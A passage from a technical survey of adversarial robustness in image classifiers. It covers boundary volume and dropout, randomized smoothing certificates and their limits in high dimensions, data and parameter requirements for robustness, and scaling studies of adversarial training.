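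They measured the boundary in three places. The first was the whole unit cube, where the results were too noisy to be useful, partly because gradients far from the data are often too small for the attack to work. The second was the set of images that differ from a training image by at most 0.2 per coordinate, or 0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. This measures how often a noisy training image lies next to the boundary, which is close to what Ford and colleagues asked about errors in noise. The third was the area around the points where lines between training images of different classes cross the boundary.

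The experiments varied the dropout rate, the share of units in a network's last hidden layer switched off at random at each training step. Dropout usually helps a network classify new images. The researchers trained ten networks at each rate from 0 to 0.5, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing.

For convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On MNIST with one training method, for example, the volume was smallest at a rate of 0.3, and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. Around the crossings between classes, the volume generally grew with the dropout rate, so a network can have less boundary near its training images even as it has more between the classes.

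For fully connected networks, the pattern depended on the data and the training method. On Fashion MNIST, the best accuracy coincided with a maximum of the volume between classes. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and volume rose and fell several times. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best networks occur at turning points of one measure or the other, but both curves are noisy and maxima and minima both count, so some coincidences are likely. Their summary claim that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is stronger than these results support.

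None of these experiments measured robust accuracy, so they neither support nor contradict the idea of exponential misalignment. The method could help test it, though, because boundary volume near real images measures closeness directly and does not depend on how far a search has moved from its starting noise.

### Extending the idea to language models

According to the perceptual manifold research, language models are likely similar in that, for any given token (a word or part of a word), exponentially many meaningless sequences would make a model predict that token next with high probability. Testing this would require a different method, because text consists of separate symbols, which a search cannot change by small amounts.

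*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, by Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, compares how adversarial training affects image and language models. It does not study how much of the input space a model assigns to each class. Adversarial training makes image models more robust but less accurate on new data. Language models that encode text as vectors gain little robustness and lose little accuracy. Models that generate text become more robust when training disturbs the values inside several of their layers. Altinisik and colleagues attribute these differences to whether the adversarial examples lie on the data manifold. They argue that examples off the manifold make a model more robust, while examples on it improve accuracy on new data.

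## Randomized smoothing: what guaranteed robustness costs as dimension grows

Robust accuracy, which the previous section used to rank networks, counts only the errors that known attacks find. Many defences looked strong until someone found a better attack. Some researchers therefore look for a certificate, a proof that no change below a stated size will alter a classifier's answer for a given picture. Proofs that follow the calculation through a network layer by layer become unmanageable for large networks. Randomized smoothing, the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), requires no knowledge of what happens inside the network. Others had proposed the method shortly before, with weaker guarantees.

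### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier, called the base classifier, and builds a new one from it, called the smoothed classifier. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

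If the base classifier gives the winning answer with probability p, and p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every input within an L2 distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the bell curve's distribution function. With σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.13 for p = 0.6, 0.64 for p = 0.9 and 1.16 for p = 0.99. Ford and colleagues used the same expression to predict how far a network's nearest error lies if its boundary is flat. Here it is a guarantee that holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies to the vote and not to the network itself.

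Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program picks the likely winner from 100 noisy copies, then uses another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. If the limit is not above 1/2, the program abstains. Even when all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is 3.8σ, and a hundred times as many copies would raise it only to 4.8σ. On a graphics card of the time, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet.

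The noise vector is far longer than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 and d = 150,528, its typical L2 length is 194, while the certified radius for p = 0.99 is 1.16. Noisy images look so unlike ordinary ones that p will be low unless the base classifier is trained on them.

### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it and keeps its shape. The vote changes only if the region that the base classifier assigns to the winning class contains too little of the moved cloud. All we know about this region is that it contains a share p of the original cloud, so we look for the worst case, which is the region with that share that contains the least of the moved cloud.

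The ratio of the moved cloud's density to the original's at any point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the move, and it rises steadily in that direction. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), the region that loses the most consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. These are all the points on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move.

For the region to contain a share p of the original cloud, the flat boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond the input. The share of the moved cloud on the near side is then

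Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this share is 91% after a move of 0.5 and 63% after a move of 1. It falls to 50% after a move of 1.16, the certified radius. The dimension d does not appear in the calculation because only the noise along the direction of the move matters.

If we know only p, we can't prove a larger radius, because the base classifier might have exactly this flat boundary. An actual smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond its certified radius. Cohen and colleagues construct one that gives the same answer everywhere, although the formula certifies only a tiny radius around one of its inputs.

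### Where dimension enters

Dimension matters when we measure changes by L-infinity size. A change of at most ε in every coordinate can have an L2 length of ε√d, so an L2 radius R guarantees an L-infinity radius of only R/√d. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) gives the same conversion. The L2 radius of 1.16 covers changes of about 5/255 per coordinate at d = 3,072, but only 0.76/255 at d = 150,528, which is less than one brightness step.

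The next table shows the ImageNet results that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 on 500 test images. The last column converts each L2 radius to brightness steps per coordinate.

| Certified L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | L-infinity size covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% | 0.33/255 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% | 0.66/255 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% | 1.3/255 |
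| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% | 2.0/255 |

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports certifying 62.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures against changes of 2/255. For changes of the same size, the ImageNet figure is about 12%. The datasets differ in number of classes as well as dimension, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

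Cohen and colleagues expected classifiers to tolerate more noise on larger pictures, which would compensate for the conversion from L2 to L-infinity radius. Averaging each 4 by 4 block of a 224 by 224 picture produces a 56 by 56 picture whose noise has a quarter of the standard deviation. A classifier that works on noisy pictures of the smaller size can therefore handle four times the noise at the larger size if the pictures are averaged first. The L2 radius becomes four times as large, and the L-infinity radius stays the same. In general, σ would have to grow as √d to keep the L-infinity radius constant.

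Raising the noise level σ in proportion to image width works when the larger images contain little new detail. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The share of images they could certify at each L-infinity perturbation size hardly changed.

Higher resolution helps less when the task changes too. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and found that the typical certified L2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet. The certified L-infinity radius therefore shrank almost as fast as 1/√d, or nearly sevenfold. They argued that people use high-resolution images mainly for tasks that need the detail, so the extra pixels are not redundant.

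The comparison again mixes dimension with task difficulty. It also holds σ fixed, although the argument depends on σ growing. Matching the CIFAR-10 radius on ImageNet would take a σ of about 1.75. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet already falls from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1, so larger images probably compensate only in part.

### Limits for every kind of noise

Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, which suits L2 distance. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally natural guarantees for other norms. But in 2020, three papers showed that no noise can do much better than Gaussian noise against L-infinity perturbations, as long as the certificate uses only the base classifier's predictions under that noise.

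Kumar and colleagues considered noise that is independent, symmetric and identically distributed in every coordinate, with standard deviation σ. Since p is a probability here, let q stand for the exponent of the norm. With two classes, the largest Lq radius that anyone can certify for all base classifiers with a given p is at most

σ / √(2(1 − p)) × d^(1/q − 1/2).

For L-infinity, 1/q is zero, so the radius falls as 1/√d. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the limit is about three times the radius that Gaussian noise already gives. At d = 150,528, the limit is 2.3/255.

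The proof uses a base classifier that adds up all the coordinates and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d and is nearly Gaussian when d is large, whatever the distribution of the noise in each coordinate. If the classifier gives the winning answer with probability p, the sum without noise is about σ√d × Φ⁻¹(p) from the threshold. An attacker who adds ε to every coordinate raises the sum by εd, and so reaches the threshold when ε is about σΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. This value matches the Gaussian certificate. The attack is the same one that Goodfellow and colleagues described for linear classifiers.

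Noise spread evenly over a cube does much worse against L-infinity changes, even though all changes up to a given L-infinity size also form a cube. If we shift a cube with sides of 2b by ε along every axis, the two cubes share only (1 − ε/2b)^d of their volume, which is close to zero unless ε is on the order of b/d or smaller. A base classifier could then give one answer in the part only the first cube covers and another in the part only the second covers. Kumar and colleagues proved that the L-infinity radius with this noise is below 2√3σ/d, which for σ = 0.5 is about a seventh of a brightness step at d = 3,072.

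A different noise shape could still help if base classifiers handled it better, which would raise p. In tests on CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that p depended on the standard deviation of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

Blum and colleagues dropped the assumption that the noise is independent across coordinates. Suppose a noise distribution protects every possible base classifier against L-infinity changes of size ε whenever the winning class leads the runner-up by more than a share δ of the votes. They proved that the variance of the noise, averaged over the coordinates, is then at least

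ε² d (1 − δ) / (800 δ²).

A change of L-infinity size ε has an L2 length on the order of ε√d in at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions. The noise must be wide enough in each of these directions to hide a shift of that length. The variances in these directions add up by Pythagoras' theorem, so the total variance grows as ε²d², or ε²d per coordinate.

For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and a lead of one half, the noise must have a standard deviation of at least 0.09 at d = 3,072 and 0.61 at d = 150,528. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so even this minimum means that noise dominates the larger picture. The constant 800 makes these minimums very loose, and Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of 2.6 in the smaller pictures and 18 in the larger ones.

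*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds the same 1/√d limit for every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. All three results concern what a certificate can prove. They do not rule out robust classifiers of large pictures or show that a particular smoothed classifier is fragile.

### Attempts to get round the limits

*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing* names double-sampling randomized smoothing as a possible solution. In addition to p, this method measures the base classifier's predictions under a second kind of noise, which rules out some of the worst-case regions in the proof.

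Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension before adding noise. Averaging 4 by 4 blocks, for example, never increases the L-infinity size of a change, so a certificate for the 56-pixel picture also covers the 224-pixel original. The radius of 1.16 then guarantees robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 3.1/255 instead of 0.76/255. Averaging removes fine detail, which may reduce accuracy. A reduction that kept the relevant detail would do better, but it must not magnify small changes, as a trained network might.

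*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) starts from a 2021 theorem that limits even L2 certificates. For any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin, the certified L2 radius is at most 5/√d times a length that roughly a share p of the noise vectors do not exceed. This limit forces the radius to shrink as the dimension d grows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. For Gaussian noise, the length in the theorem is about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension.

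*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% for changes of L1 size 0.5 and 76.1% for changes of size 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison had 69.8% and 29.2%. The new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear around each input, which makes certification nearly ten times faster. Because the network is only approximately linear, these figures are guarantees only if the calculation also accounts for the approximation error.

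They also mean little for L-infinity changes. With an L1 size of 3.0, an attacker can change three of the 3,072 values from black to full brightness, but can change all of them equally by only a quarter of a brightness step each.

### More training data and more parameters

The limits above apply to one method. Two other theorems give costs that any training method must pay, provided the data meet certain assumptions.

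Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes with opposite averages, +1 or −1 in each coordinate, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). A single labelled example is then enough to learn an accurate classifier in any dimension. To resist L-infinity changes of size ε, the number of examples must grow, up to a logarithmic factor, as

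ε² √d.

A simple learner uses the average of n examples as its weights, and each of the d weights is off by about d^(1/4)/√n. An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can exploit all these errors at once, which shifts the score by about ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n. The difference between the classes contributes about d to the score, so the attack fails only if n is larger than about ε²√d. Going from 3,072 to 150,528 coordinates multiplies the required number of examples by seven.

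The result depends on noise whose standard deviation grows with d. If the standard deviation stayed fixed, the errors in the weights would not grow, and a fixed number of examples would be enough. The result also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1, so rounding each coordinate before classifying removes small changes without requiring more examples.

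Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered the number of adjustable parameters, P. They assumed that the labels are partly random and that the classifier fits n training examples more closely than this randomness should allow. For inputs scaled to a length of about 1, its output must then change somewhere at a rate per unit of L2 distance of at least about

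√(nd/P).

A model can fit n training examples with about n parameters, but it needs about nd to fit them smoothly, where d is the dimension of the input. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, nd is 154 million, and for ImageNet's 1.28 million it is about 190 billion.

The theorem assumes strong concentration of measure, either across all the inputs or within each of a moderate number of clusters. If d were 26, Pope and colleagues' estimate of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10, a smooth fit would need only 1.3 million parameters. The law also gives only a necessary condition, and even networks with more than 154 million parameters are not robust after ordinary training.

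### How far adversarial training has come

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, but it achieves much higher accuracy against known attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how it improves with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of varying quality, then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack.

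They used the formulas to work out how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. A network with 79 million parameters beat an earlier leading network with 267 million by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computing for training. Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% for changes of L-infinity size 8/255, up from the previous record of 71.07%, and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered pictures. They tested with AutoAttack, the combination of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings.

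The formulas also predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing and perfect artificial pictures. Coming close to that would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. The best network in the study used somewhat more than 10^21, so the estimate extends the fitted curve by almost nine orders of magnitude.

To find out where the missing 10% comes from, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, the three averaged 90.46% on the whole test set, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network.

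The definitions of an adversarial example therefore differ on about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set at this perturbation size. Counting these pictures as the network's errors makes it look less robust than it is. Without them, its robust accuracy is 79.49% and the human average is 96.46%.

The match between the two 90% figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Three researchers are a small sample, and they misjudged some of the pictures even before they were altered. Their accuracy on the originals was about 25% higher than on the altered versions, which implies that three or four of the ten percentage points they missed come from pictures that were already hard. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have lowered the researchers' score further.

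The formulas predict slow progress between 74% and 90%, so a gain of a few points would fit them and would hardly test the ceiling. Robust accuracy well above 90% on the full test set would contradict the ceiling, if the labels and the allowed changes stayed the same. If invalid pictures cause the ceiling, a better training method could make the computing estimate obsolete without affecting the ceiling.

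The large adversarially trained network from 2023 described earlier had a robust accuracy of 56.1% on ImageNet at 224 pixels, for changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value. Certifying robustness to all such changes through L2 distance would require a radius of 6.1, about twice the radius at which Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of images.
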